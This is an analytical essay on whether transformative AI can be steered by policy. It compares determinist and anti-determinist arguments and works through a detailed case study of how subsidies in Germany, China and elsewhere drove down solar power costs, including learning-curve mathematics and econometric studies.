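# What past efforts to steer energy and other technologies show about steering transformative AI

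## The argument over whether AI can be steered

Steering technology means deliberately changing which technologies people develop or use, how fast those technologies arrive, or in what order. Governments, companies and scientists have all tried to do this at times. Some governments have paid for technologies that buyers did not yet want at full price. Others have banned technologies or set standards that manufacturers could not yet meet. In genetic engineering, scientists themselves were the first to call a halt. The best-known recent example of steering is solar power, which public subsidies helped turn from a niche product into one of the cheapest sources of electricity. Older examples include the ozone treaty, limits on car exhaust, and controls on nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

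Some people expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and want to slow its more dangerous forms or speed up safer ones. They often cite clean energy as proof that this is possible. Their opponents answer that inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist, and that policy can change little besides the date.

### Differential technology development

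Much of the dispute concerns differential technology development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. Bostrom wrote that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, but that people can affect the rate of development and perhaps the sequence. Bostrom also allowed that an imperfectly enforced ban is sometimes good enough. A few smuggled canisters of an ozone-destroying chemical do little damage, whereas a single escape of a self-replicating weapon could be fatal.

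In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders, with low-emission energy as the model. Other technologies can do the work of coal and oil with less harm, so it matters which matures first. A companion post, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, sorts technologies by how they affect risk. Risk-increasing technologies do harm gradually or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, as a catalytic converter does for a car. Defensive technologies protect people from a risky technology without changing it, as a vaccine might against an engineered virus. Substitute technologies do the same job as another technology and can replace it, and the post focuses on those that do so at lower risk.

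For the method to work, somebody must foresee or recognise the harm, and somebody must be able to change the relative timing of the technologies involved. Sandbrink and colleagues judge that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps that judgement and the energy example under a new name.

Nielsen worries about the requirement for foresight. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looked defensive, would make the United States readier to strike first. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies worth hastening included superintelligence, because it would help to manage the dangers of nanotechnology, and Nielsen suspects that few people would include it today. AI systems are often harder to classify as helpful or harmful than solar panels and coal plants are.

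### The case against steering

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

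Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. They think AI fits the pattern too. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a GPT-4-level model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

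The rest of the evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find independently.

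They then address apparent exceptions, such as the retreat from nuclear power, which they attribute to the availability of substitutes that work nearly as well at nearly the same price. Such substitutes, they argue, make a technology easy to restrict. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing comparable can replace them. They also cite older failures to control technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but did not stop Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years. The essay concludes that governments may delay or regulate a technology that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, but will not get the world to give it up.

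On this view, AI is about as hard to restrain as a technology can be, because in principle a machine could do any task and a country that abstained would fall behind. Augmenting AI (AI built to help people do a task rather than replace them) would only be a stage on the way to full automation. Barnett and colleagues give the example of cleaning rooms. A person has to be in the room to use even the best vacuum cleaner, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They also think full automation is desirable, chiefly because of the medicine and abundance it could bring. The essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at the company, so the authors stand to gain if engineers believe the argument, though that does not make it wrong.

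The essay makes a sweeping claim, that technologies emerge in a more or less fixed order, and a more modest one, that nobody can hold back a technology for long if it has no substitute and richly rewards whoever adopts it. Someone could reject the sweeping claim entirely and still think the modest one is right about AI.

### Drago's reply

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the essay section by section. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI to work for individual users, so this side of the argument also has a business interest. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God has settled in advance who will be saved. Drago objects that belief in a fixed technological future relieves people of blame for what they choose to build.

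Drago uses the wheel as evidence against convergence. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya even built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but ran no carts on them. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals. Drago replies that people can push barrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. Drago also cites a Greek astronomical calculator from the second century BC that was unmatched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD, Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years, and the many societies that never formed a state.

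These cases seriously weaken the claim that societies always find the one efficient solution, but they weaken the modest claim about competition less. Drago argues that the stateless societies were stateless because they lacked the kind of competition that produces states, which is close to saying that competition does produce them. Wheeled transport also reached Mexico when conquerors who already had it brought it there.

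Drago objects that Mechanize's thesis becomes unfalsifiable if any missing invention can count as merely late. A defender might say, for example, that Mexico City is full of cars today, so wheeled vehicles did arrive eventually. Drago sees the same defect in the talk of decisive advantage: if people don't adopt a technology, the determinist can always say that it must not have offered much of an advantage. This is a fair criticism of how the essay handles its exceptions. But the thesis can be repaired by first using the facts of the time to determine whether a technology had a substitute and what its adopters stood to gain, and only then looking at what happened to it.

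Drago's example of steering through public effort alone is the Apollo programme. There was no commercial demand for a moon landing, but the American government paid for one and gave early makers of integrated circuits a steady customer. Drago attributes to Mechanize the view that Apollo does not count because it was useless, although the founders' essay never mentions Apollo. A better reason for caution is that Apollo shows only that a rich state can speed up a technology, not that it can hold back one that firms want to sell. The government also acted out of rivalry with the Soviet Union, and rivalry is the force that Barnett and colleagues expect to drive AI. Drago thinks some of the technology might otherwise have taken decades longer, but offers no estimate of what would have happened without the programme.

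Renewable energy is the more important example in the reply. Barnett and colleagues treat energy as an easy case because it has so many substitutes, but Drago points out that fossil fuels had no good clean substitute for a long time. People saw the harm coming, and investors and governments funded wind and solar while these were still too expensive to compete, and kept funding them until they became competitive. If that is right, policy can help create substitutes, and "there is no substitute for AI that replaces workers" describes a present situation that could change. This is the best argument in the exchange, but it leaves open whether AI is similar enough to electricity. A kettle boils just as well on solar power as on coal power, but nobody has yet shown that AI that assists workers can substitute as well for AI that replaces them.

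Drago also uses the history of AI to argue against the determinists. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Drago concludes that people chose to make AI arrive sooner. Mechanize's point about computing power is compatible with this. Hardware determined the earliest date anyone could have trained GPT-4, and human decisions strongly influenced how soon after that date somebody did.

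### Does repeated invention show a fixed order?

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented about 150 simultaneous inventions in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, by the count in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton even called discoveries made only once the "residual cases". But these lists do not show how many inventions had only one inventor, so they cannot establish what share were simultaneous.

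Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that estimate how often researchers independently make the same discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project; if they were on average halfway through, the risk over a whole project was around 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The figure from American patent records is far lower. Until 2013 the patent office ran a formal contest when two parties claimed the same invention, and these contests involved about 0.02% of successful applications.

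Clancy uses these rates to ask what would happen if a discoverer had dropped the idea. If *p* is the chance in any one year that somebody else completes it, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This is 67% when *p* is 2% and 54% when *p* is 3%, so a typical idea would probably stay undiscovered for two decades. The calculation uses the same constant *p* for every idea, but more scientists work on problems that look important. The most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If *p* is 10% for an important idea, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%.

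Isolated communities in modern science make a better test than the Aztecs. After the First World War broke out, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% from its pre-war level, and the topics the two sides worked on drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet colleagues had studied at length. Clancy concludes that the core of knowledge would develop in much the same way under different historical conditions, but that more specialised knowledge would not. In a later essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, he suspects that the major technological paradigms emerge eventually, but thinks that policy can greatly affect their timing, sequence and details.

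That puts Clancy on Mechanize's side about eventual arrival and against it about order. The logic of prerequisites points the same way. Telescopes have to come after lenses, but that puts no constraint on two inventions when neither needs the other. Three technologies that share one prerequisite, and are otherwise independent, can arrive in six different orders. Nor does invention always follow promptly once the parts are to hand. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who describes a map of more than 1,550 technologies in Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, found that the hourglass, which needs little beyond blown glass and sand, has left no trace before the fourteenth century. Glass-blowing is some two thousand years old, and mechanical clocks appeared first. (An older hourglass may yet turn up, since the map dates each invention by the earliest surviving evidence.)

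Simultaneous invention also need not mean that a technology was inevitable. Hall and Héroult did not know each other, but they read the same chemistry and faced the same demand for cheap aluminium. Their coincidence suggests that inventors respond to shared conditions, and governments can change some of those conditions, such as prices, research budgets and law.

A determinist may still say that hourglasses and Maya roads come from societies without modern competition. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that under capitalism an "economic force field" makes technical change follow a more regular path than it did in ancient China or Rome. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, replies that nobody has found a principled way to decide which societies count as evidence, and that scholars cannot even agree on what the industrial revolution required. Maas is right that the old cases belong in the record,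 but recent ones deserve more weight for AI because AI companies and the states behind them face rivals. No one has a reliable estimate of how often restraint succeeds in any period. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, but many have not yet been analyzed.

Even if Mechanize is right that choices only delay things, delay can still be worth having. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who does not know whether a new technology is in a good or a bad state, and who learns more as people use it. The model can also allow for repair, where a bad technology becomes a good one at a rate that depends on time and the scale of use. That rate is no higher at large scale than at small, because widespread harms are harder to fix. Going slowly gives people time to discover the harm and fix it, but the benefit depends on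 somebody using that time, which a delay does not guarantee.

### Redirecting and guiding

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson believe that governments and citizens can redirect technology as well as delay it. In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, they argue that digital technology leans too far towards automation and surveillance because a few large firms choose its direction. They would first change how people talk about technology, so that the public and investors ask whom an invention serves as well as how clever it is. Next, they want countervailing powers, such as unions and civic groups, that are strong enough to make firms address that question. Governments would then change firms' incentives through taxes, antitrust law and support for tools that make workers more productive or give them new tasks. Acemoglu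 and Johnson do not ask governments to block automation or officials to design algorithms.

Slides for a talk on the book *Power and Progress* present energy as proof that societies can redirect technology, with a chart of the cost of renewable electricity from the 1980s to 2021. The chart shows that costs fell, but the analogy with AI depends on how much of the fall public policy caused, which the chart doesn't show.

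In Noahpinion's *Book review* of *Power and Progress*, the economics blogger Noah Smith objects that the book gives no example of a union or government that got a company to take a different technological path for the sake of workers. The 1960s unions that the book praises demanded training, which prepared workers for machines that were coming anyway. Smith also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which inventions will replace people. Experts expected AI to displace radiologists, but demand for them grew. Acemoglu's own research linked industrial robots to job losses, but later studies from Canada, Spain, Japan and elsewhere mostly found that firms with more robots hired more people. Smith would rather leave the direction of invention alone and raise workers' share of income afterwards, for instance with wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital.

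Smith's objection applies to extending the energy case to AI, not to the energy case itself, since governments already knew that a solar panel emits less carbon in use than a coal plant. In a passage the review quotes, Acemoglu and Johnson concede that effects on wages and inequality are much harder to assess than effects on the climate.

Adam Michael Bauer and Gernot Wagner, who study climate economics at the University of Chicago and Columbia Business School respectively, take a milder position in *The AI Revolution Mirrors the Green Transition* (June 2026). They write that both transitions need trillions of dollars up front and threaten many workers' jobs, and that one superpower has a long lead in each, the United States in chip design and China in clean technology. They call both changes "all but inevitable" and think it senseless to try to block them. They want governments to guide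 the changes instead by retraining workers, sharing the gains with the towns that host the data centres and wind farms, and issuing permits faster.

Bauer and Wagner compare AI to solar panels, the new technology whose arrival needs managing. For Drago, and more or less for Acemoglu and Johnson, AI that replaces workers corresponds to coal, and the solar panels are a different kind of AI that does not yet exist at scale. "Guide, do not block" is sensible advice if the coming technology is broadly the one people want, but it is less useful to someone who thinks the wrong version is winning. The green transition also became inevitable only fairly recently. In the 1980s, solar power was far from being cheaper than coal.

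### Five questions for the historical cases

Whether steering works seems to depend on facts that differ from one technology to the next. Five questions bring them out.

1. What was the harm? Differential technology development needs somebody to recognise a danger in time, and that is easier with a measured pollutant than with a forecast.
2. Was there a substitute? Mechanize and Drago agree that this matters a great deal. They disagree about whether policy can create one, so it is important to know if the substitute already existed when the policy began.
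3. Who gained by not complying? Barnett and colleagues predict that restraint will fail wherever a country or company that breaks ranks wins a large advantage quickly. A case in which the gains from cheating were large and restraint held anyway would count against them.
4. Could compliance be measured? A regulator can test a car's exhaust or count missiles. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that sorting automation from other uses of digital technology is difficult enough to make a tax on it impractical for now.
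5. How long did it take? Barnett and colleagues discount the restraint on human cloning because it has lasted only about a generation. Speed matters on the other side too, because renewable energy needed decades of support before it could compete, and Drago fears that augmenting AI will lose its market if automation takes too many people's wages first.

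## Solar power: how public policy made it cheap

Drago's best argument against Mechanize was that governments paid for clean energy until it was cheap enough to compete. This accurately describes solar power, but it is harder to say how much of the fall in price the payments caused.

### From satellites to power stations

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. It turned about 6% of the sunlight reaching it into electricity, but it cost far too much for anyone with access to a grid. Satellites had no grid to draw on, and in 1958 the American satellite Vanguard 1 carried solar cells into orbit. Space programmes remained important customers for two decades. Uses on the ground could make do with cheaper, less reliable cells, and they overtook uses in space in 1980, according to *Evaluating the causes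 of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018).

Governments alarmed about oil paid for much of the early work on solar panels for use on Earth. After Arab producers cut oil supplies in 1973, Japan launched the Sunshine Project, a research programme. The United States followed in 1975 with a programme at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that paid for research and bought panels in batches, with stricter requirements each time. *Ray of Hope?*, a study of Chinese policy by Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), shows a price of roughly $100 per watt of output in full sun in the mid-1970s, in 2024 dollars. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that making a panel cost $29.07 per watt in 1980 and $4.08 in 2001, in 2015 dollars.

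In 2000 Germany adopted a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed above-market price for electricity from a favoured source. The owner of a new solar roof received about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times the market price. Electricity customers covered the difference through their bills. The law also lowered the rate for new installations each year, so manufacturers had to keep cutting costs.

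A feed-in tariff fixes the price of the electricity when somebody invests, so lenders face little risk. This matters because nearly all the cost of solar power comes at the start. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) cites an estimate that well-designed long-term contracts can cut the cost of electricity by 30–40% through better financing alone.

Buyers responded strongly to these tariffs. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden 2022) plots quarterly panel sales against the tariff in each country from 2010 to 2015. Japanese sales were low until the government introduced a tariff after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and then rose. German sales dropped from mid-2012 as the government lowered its tariff, even though panels were still getting cheaper.

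Chinese firms supplied most of the panels. Chinese city governments began to subsidise solar manufacturers in 2007 with cash, tax breaks and cheap land, when the industry made panels mainly for export. China's share of the world market rose from almost nothing in 2005 to 60% in 2013, according to figures collected in *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025). After the financial crisis weakened demand abroad, the central and provincial governments also paid for installations in China. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues report that the world price of panels fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, while installed capacity grew 173-fold.

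Dardour, Ayres and Zamora of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) report that the average large new solar plant in 2025 produced electricity at $44 per megawatt-hour, counting construction, finance and upkeep over its life, which was 89% less than in 2010. Building the plant cost $667 per kilowatt, down from $5,399 in 2010. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant could. Solar panels produce nothing at night, but batteries have become cheap too. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) reports that in sunny regions, solar power with enough storage to run round the clock costs $54–82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $70–85 for a new coal plant in China.

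Solar panels sold in Europe for $0.07 to $0.25 per watt in early 2026, depending on the type. Better technology explains only part of the recent fall in prices. Panel prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, which Dardour and colleagues attribute mainly to Chinese firms building more factories than the market needed. Some firms then sold panels close to or below production cost.

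### The learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this pattern a learning curve, or Wright's law, and write it as

C(x) = C₀ (x / x₀)^(−b)

where x is cumulative output (every unit anyone has made so far), x₀ and C₀ are cumulative output and unit cost at the starting point, and b sets how steep the curve is. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The fixed percentage, known as the learning rate, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b), as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) sets out. Wright's aeroplanes had a learning rate of 20%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Solar panels have had about the same rate since the 1970s.

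Suppose a clean product with a 20% learning rate costs four times as much as its dirty rival. After n doublings of cumulative output, it costs 4 × 0.8ⁿ times the rival's price. The two are equal when n = ln 4 / ln 1.25, or about 6.2, so cumulative output must grow by a factor of 2^6.2, which is roughly 74.

Until then somebody has to cover the gap on every unit. Let the starting cumulative output be 1, and let the rival's price be 1. Making everything between the start and the crossing point costs

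∫₁⁷⁴ 4x^(−0.32) dx ≈ 103

and buyers who pay only the rival's price contribute 73. The subsidy is the remaining 30, or thirty times what the starting output would cost at the rival's price. If the world had made one gigawatt of panels at the start and the rival's price were $1 per watt, the bill would be about $30 billion. About 12 of the 30 fall due before the product's cost has halved, and 18 afterwards, when the gap per unit is smaller but volumes are much larger. A government that sticks to such a plan will see its costs rise for years while the technology is visibly getting better.

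The answer depends heavily on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Growth in cumulative output | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.2 | about 9,100-fold | about 1,600 |
| 20% | 6.2 | about 74-fold | about 30 |
| 30% | 3.9 | about 15-fold | about 8 |

If the industry is still small when it starts, a rich country could reasonably pay for the whole fall in cost by itself at a learning rate of 20% or 30%, but probably not at 10%. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that the learning curve holds only once a product is on the market, and that costs may even rise before then. The satellite years and the early research programmes belong to that earlier stage.

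These sums are the economic case for subsidising a young technology. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes a loop in which a subsidy lowers the price, the lower price raises demand, and the extra production lowers the cost again. The loop works only if more production makes the product cheaper.

### Why the curve cannot show what caused the fall

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) spells out the usual causal reading of a learning curve, in which cumulative output measures experience, experience leads firms to improve the product, and the improvements reduce its cost. But the same curve could appear if falling costs caused output to grow, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

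The same pattern could also appear if output and cost were unrelated. For example, output might double every two years because incomes are rising, while costs fall by 20% every two years because of discoveries in an unrelated industry. A plot of cost against cumulative output would then fit a learning rate of 20% perfectly, though making more units did nothing to reduce the cost. In general, if output grows exponentially at rate g and cost falls exponentially at rate m, the plot gives Wright's law with b = m/g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Cumulative output tends to grow smoothly, because a running total evens out good and bad years, so the two explanations are hard to separate in practice.

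The economist William Nordhaus shows in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that this is a basic statistical problem, and that estimates of the learning rate will generally be too high. Research spending adds to the error because, if laboratories improve a product while its sales grow, the estimated effect of production in a simple learning curve includes the effect of the laboratories' work. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism but accepts that the evidence for learning in solar panels is strong.

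IRENA's own estimates show how odd fitted learning rates can be. For the cost of building solar plants, Dardour and colleagues find a rate of 34% worldwide, but 15% in Brazil, 22% in China and 49% in Europe. A likely explanation for Europe's high rate is that it installed many panels early, so its total has doubled fewer times since, while it bought panels that Chinese factories had learned to make ever more cheaply. European builders are unlikely to be three times as good at learning as Brazilian ones.

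To separate the causes, researchers need a case in which something other than price drove production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered aircraft and ships because of the war, whether or not prices had fallen. Production also rose and then fell, as a seminar notice at INET Oxford explains, so experience did not grow steadily with time. The study found that experience and outside progress contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

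Solar panels differ from bombers, but an even split between experience and outside progress can still be applied to the earlier example. If cost falls 20% with each doubling and experience deserves half the credit, a doubling by itself lowers cost by about 11%. If subsidies make output double every two years, the product matches its rival after about 12 years. Outside progress alone, with no production at all, would take about 25 years, so the subsidies in this example would roughly halve the wait.

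### What made panels cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues examined the panel itself instead of using the learning curve. Their equation for its cost per watt adds up the costs of silicon, other materials such as glass and metal paste, and running the factory. It then divides the sum by the panel's power and allows for faulty units that the maker has to throw away. They put in figures for three different years.

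| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt (2015 dollars) | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 |
| Share of sunlight converted | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Silicon price per kilogram (2015 dollars) | 126 | 36 | 26 |
| Thickness of silicon wafer (micrometres) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Share of production without faults | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Typical factory output per year (megawatts) | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

Everything in the table changed at once, and each improvement affected how much the others saved. For instance, thinner wafers save less money when silicon is cheap. To estimate each variable's contribution, Kavlak and colleagues took a kind of average of each cost component over the period and multiplied it by the logarithm of the factor by which the variable changed. Between 1980 and 2001, efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, and ln(13/8) is about 0.49. Efficiency affects all three components, whose averages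 add up to about $12.30 per watt. Multiplying that sum by 0.49 gives about $6, or 24% of the $25 fall in cost.

No single improvement dominated the fall in solar's cost over the whole period from 1980 to 2012. Higher efficiency accounts for 23% of the fall, cheaper non-silicon materials for 21%, cheaper silicon for 16%, and using less silicon for 14%. Larger wafers and larger factories contributed 11% each, and fewer faults 7%. One other factor raised the cost slightly.

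Kavlak and colleagues then sorted the improvements by cause. They attributed 59% of the fall in cost to research and development, which they defined as anything that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line. Economies of scale accounted for 22%, and learning by doing, in the narrow sense of getting better through routine manufacturing, for only 7%. The growth of factories mattered more in later years, accounting for 36% of the fall from 2001 to 2012.

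Their main estimate is that policies that enlarged the market, such as feed-in tariffs, caused about 60% of the fall. This figure combines the effects of economies of scale, learning by doing and half of the research. They credit half of the research effect to private research because companies and governments spent similar amounts, and a dollar from each was probably about equally useful. If private research achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the share drops to about a third.

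The study's engineering is persuasive, but its 60% estimate is less certain. The estimate counts all factory growth and all private research as results of policy, although some customers, such as the owners of remote cabins and radio masts, would have bought panels anyway. But it leaves out public research, which is also policy. Kavlak and colleagues estimate separately that up to 23% of the fall came from outside the solar industry. Until the mid-2000s, for example, panel makers used silicon that chip makers had rejected.

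The dates in the table also show that Germany's tariff came too late to have had much effect on the 86% fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2001. Germany and China deserve credit for a later stage, when costs fell from about $4 per watt to well below $1 and solar power went from a niche product to a competitor of coal.

### Removing the subsidies from a model

The cost equation explains what changed in a panel, but not what manufacturers would have done with fewer customers. To estimate that, Gerarden modeled 15 firms that made about 70% of conventional panels and sold them in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world. In the model, each firm decides how many panels to sell and whether to invest in making them more efficient, which lowers its future costs. Gerarden estimated how buyers respond to prices and subsidies, and inferred the firms' costs from their sales. From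 how often firms improved their panels, Gerarden also estimated that each improvement cost them about $109 million. The model can then be run again without the subsidies to buyers.

Without the subsidies, people would have installed 51% fewer panels between 2010 and 2015 if costs had still fallen as they did. If firms had also responded to the smaller market by innovating less, people would have installed 78% fewer, and prices would have fallen only about a third as much.

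The last two figures rest on a large assumption. The model directly covers only improvements in efficiency, which explain between 3% and 32% of the fall in costs over those years. To get to 78%, Gerarden (*Management Science*, 2023) assumes that subsidies brought about other savings in the same proportion, and calls the result "somewhat speculative". In a stricter version that counts only the efficiency gains, innovation raises the estimated economic benefits of the subsidies by just 4%, compared with 116–139% in the preferred version. It is well supported that the subsidies led to many more panel sales, and plausible, though not directly measured, that they also caused two-thirds of the price fall.

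Banares-Sanchez and colleagues studied how city subsidies affected solar manufacturers in China. They read every Chinese solar regulation they could find in a legal database and identified 78 city subsidies, in 43 of 358 cities, by 2020. They compared each subsidised city with a weighted mix of unsubsidised cities whose solar industries had previously developed in the same way. In cities that introduced a subsidy, patenting rose by an average of 64%, and solar firms' revenue, capacity and exports also grew. Subsidies for production and innovation did much more for local industry than subsidies for installing panels.

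A city might have gained at its neighbours' expense, so Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model of the whole country in which firms can take business from each other but also learn from each other's inventions. They estimate that the city subsidies account for 38% of the growth in the industry's revenue and 50% of the fall in solar prices, and that each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, not counting climate benefits. Subsidies for innovation gave the best value in the model, but no city tried them without production subsidies, so there is no direct evidence for that ranking.

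The Chinese 50% and Gerarden's two-thirds add up to more than the entire fall in price. The studies cover different periods, but the total could exceed 100% even if the periods matched, because each study removes one policy and keeps the other. Gerarden removes the payments to buyers and keeps the Chinese support for manufacturers, while Banares-Sanchez and colleagues remove the city subsidies and keep foreign demand. German demand would have lowered prices less without Chinese factories, which would themselves have had fewer customers without the German tariff. When two policies depend on each other like this, each can be responsible for half or more of the result.

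### Did the subsidies hold back invention elsewhere?

Cheap Chinese panels also drove many foreign manufacturers out of business, which may have ended some of the research that would have improved later panels. Gentile and colleagues examined this with patent records. A company takes out patents where it expects to sell, so they used the records to identify which non-Chinese firms depended on markets that Chinese exporters were about to enter. From 2013 onwards, the firms that depended more on these markets patented less.

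They then put this into a model of the world economy in which scientists choose between solar and other energy research. In the short run, Chinese subsidies speed up the adoption of solar power. In the long run, they can slow it down, because research moves to China from the United States, where researchers are assumed to be more productive. That conclusion depends on American researchers keeping their advantage. Gentile and colleagues doubt that research productivity has stayed constant and describe their results as preliminary. By 2019, Chinese firms were filing 89% of the world's solar patents, so the assumption that the American advantage will last needs more support. The finding that patents were lost abroad is more convincing than this long-run result.

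Feed-in tariffs may also have been a poor way to encourage invention. *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies* (Baum, Lööf and colleagues, 2026) followed about 2,100 firms in 12 European countries. Firms exposed to more research subsidies and more direct public investment in solar power took out more solar patents, whereas firms exposed to higher feed-in tariffs took out fewer. These are associations, as Baum and colleagues stress, and other differences between countries may explain them. But a tariff does reward firms that can quickly deliver many panels of the existing kind. Its benefit may have come mostly through larger factories, which fits the growing role of scale after 2001.

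### Would it have happened anyway?

A sceptic can accept much of this and still doubt that subsidies made much difference. The sceptic would argue that people who favour subsidies like to believe they work, and that technology was improving everywhere in these decades. Until somebody proves otherwise, the sceptic would assume that general progress and ordinary commercial incentives caused most of the fall in solar's price.

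The sceptic is right to ask for proof, since a falling learning curve does not provide it. Some of the evidence also supports the sceptic's view. Solar manufacturers got cheap silicon and much of their knowledge of how to grow and slice crystals from the chip industry, and about half the savings in the wartime data came with the passage of time.

Even so, policy probably had a substantial effect. Ordinary commercial incentives were weak for most of this history, because households on the grid had no financial reason to buy electricity at several times the usual price. Sales rose when governments offered subsidies and fell when they cut them. The industry grew faster in Chinese cities that subsidised it than in similar cities that did not. Estimates of how much of the price decline was due to policy rely on debatable assumptions, but Kavlak's group, Gerarden, and Banares-Sanchez and colleagues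 used very different methods, and all three put the share at half or more for the policies they examined. The pessimistic version of the Kavlak estimate is still a third.

These studies do not estimate when solar power would have become cheap without public support. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) provides a comparable estimate for electric cars. It simulates the Chinese market without the national purchase subsidy, allowing for slower progress in batteries and fewer new models, and finds that adoption runs about three years late. The delay for solar power would probably have been longer, because batteries also had a market in phones and laptops and the simulation removes only one of China's policies. With no public support for solar power at all, a delay of one or two decades seems reasonable, although that is a guess.

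This history is consistent with the milder determinist view that major technologies arrive eventually. Solar cells existed in 1954 and would presumably have become cheap at some point. Policy changed when that happened, and therefore whether cheap solar was available while countries were still deciding what to build in place of old coal plants. A sceptic may argue that governments should have built more nuclear plants, since fission already worked. Even if that would have been a better use of the money, the spending on solar still made it cheap sooner.

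### Solar power and the five questions

Scientists could measure carbon dioxide and trace it to its sources, so there was little doubt that solar power was cleaner than fossil fuels. But fear of climate change was only one motive for supporting it. The programmes of the 1970s came from concerns about oil, and Chinese city officials wanted economic growth, which helped their careers. Support for solar power lasted partly because it served these different aims.

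**Was there a substitute?** One existed, but at a price almost nobody would pay. Public money turned it into a serious competitor, which supports Drago's claim that policy can create substitutes. It did not have to start from nothing, however. The cell already worked when governments took an interest in it, and the remaining task was to make it cheaper. (Whether cheap solar power has actually reduced the use of fossil fuels is a separate matter.)

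**Who gained by not complying?** Nobody had to give anything up, so there was nothing to comply with. A country could wait for others to pay. German subsidies spurred innovation that led people to install more panels, and Gerarden estimates that 86% of those extra panels were installed outside Germany. Germany paid anyway, and Chinese cities competed to join in because they could win an export industry, so rivalry helped the policy. Solar power therefore doesn't test Barnett and colleagues' prediction that restraint fails when defecting is profitable.

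The results of solar policy were very easy to measure. A meter counts kilowatt-hours, and a laboratory can check a panel's efficiency in minutes, so governments could pay for exactly what they wanted and see each year what it cost. AI safety would need a similar unit of measurement before it could have a similar learning curve.

**How long did it take?** Solar power reached its 2025 prices about fifty years after the oil shock and twenty-five years after the German tariff. Support rose and fell, but when one government lost interest, another was always willing to buy.

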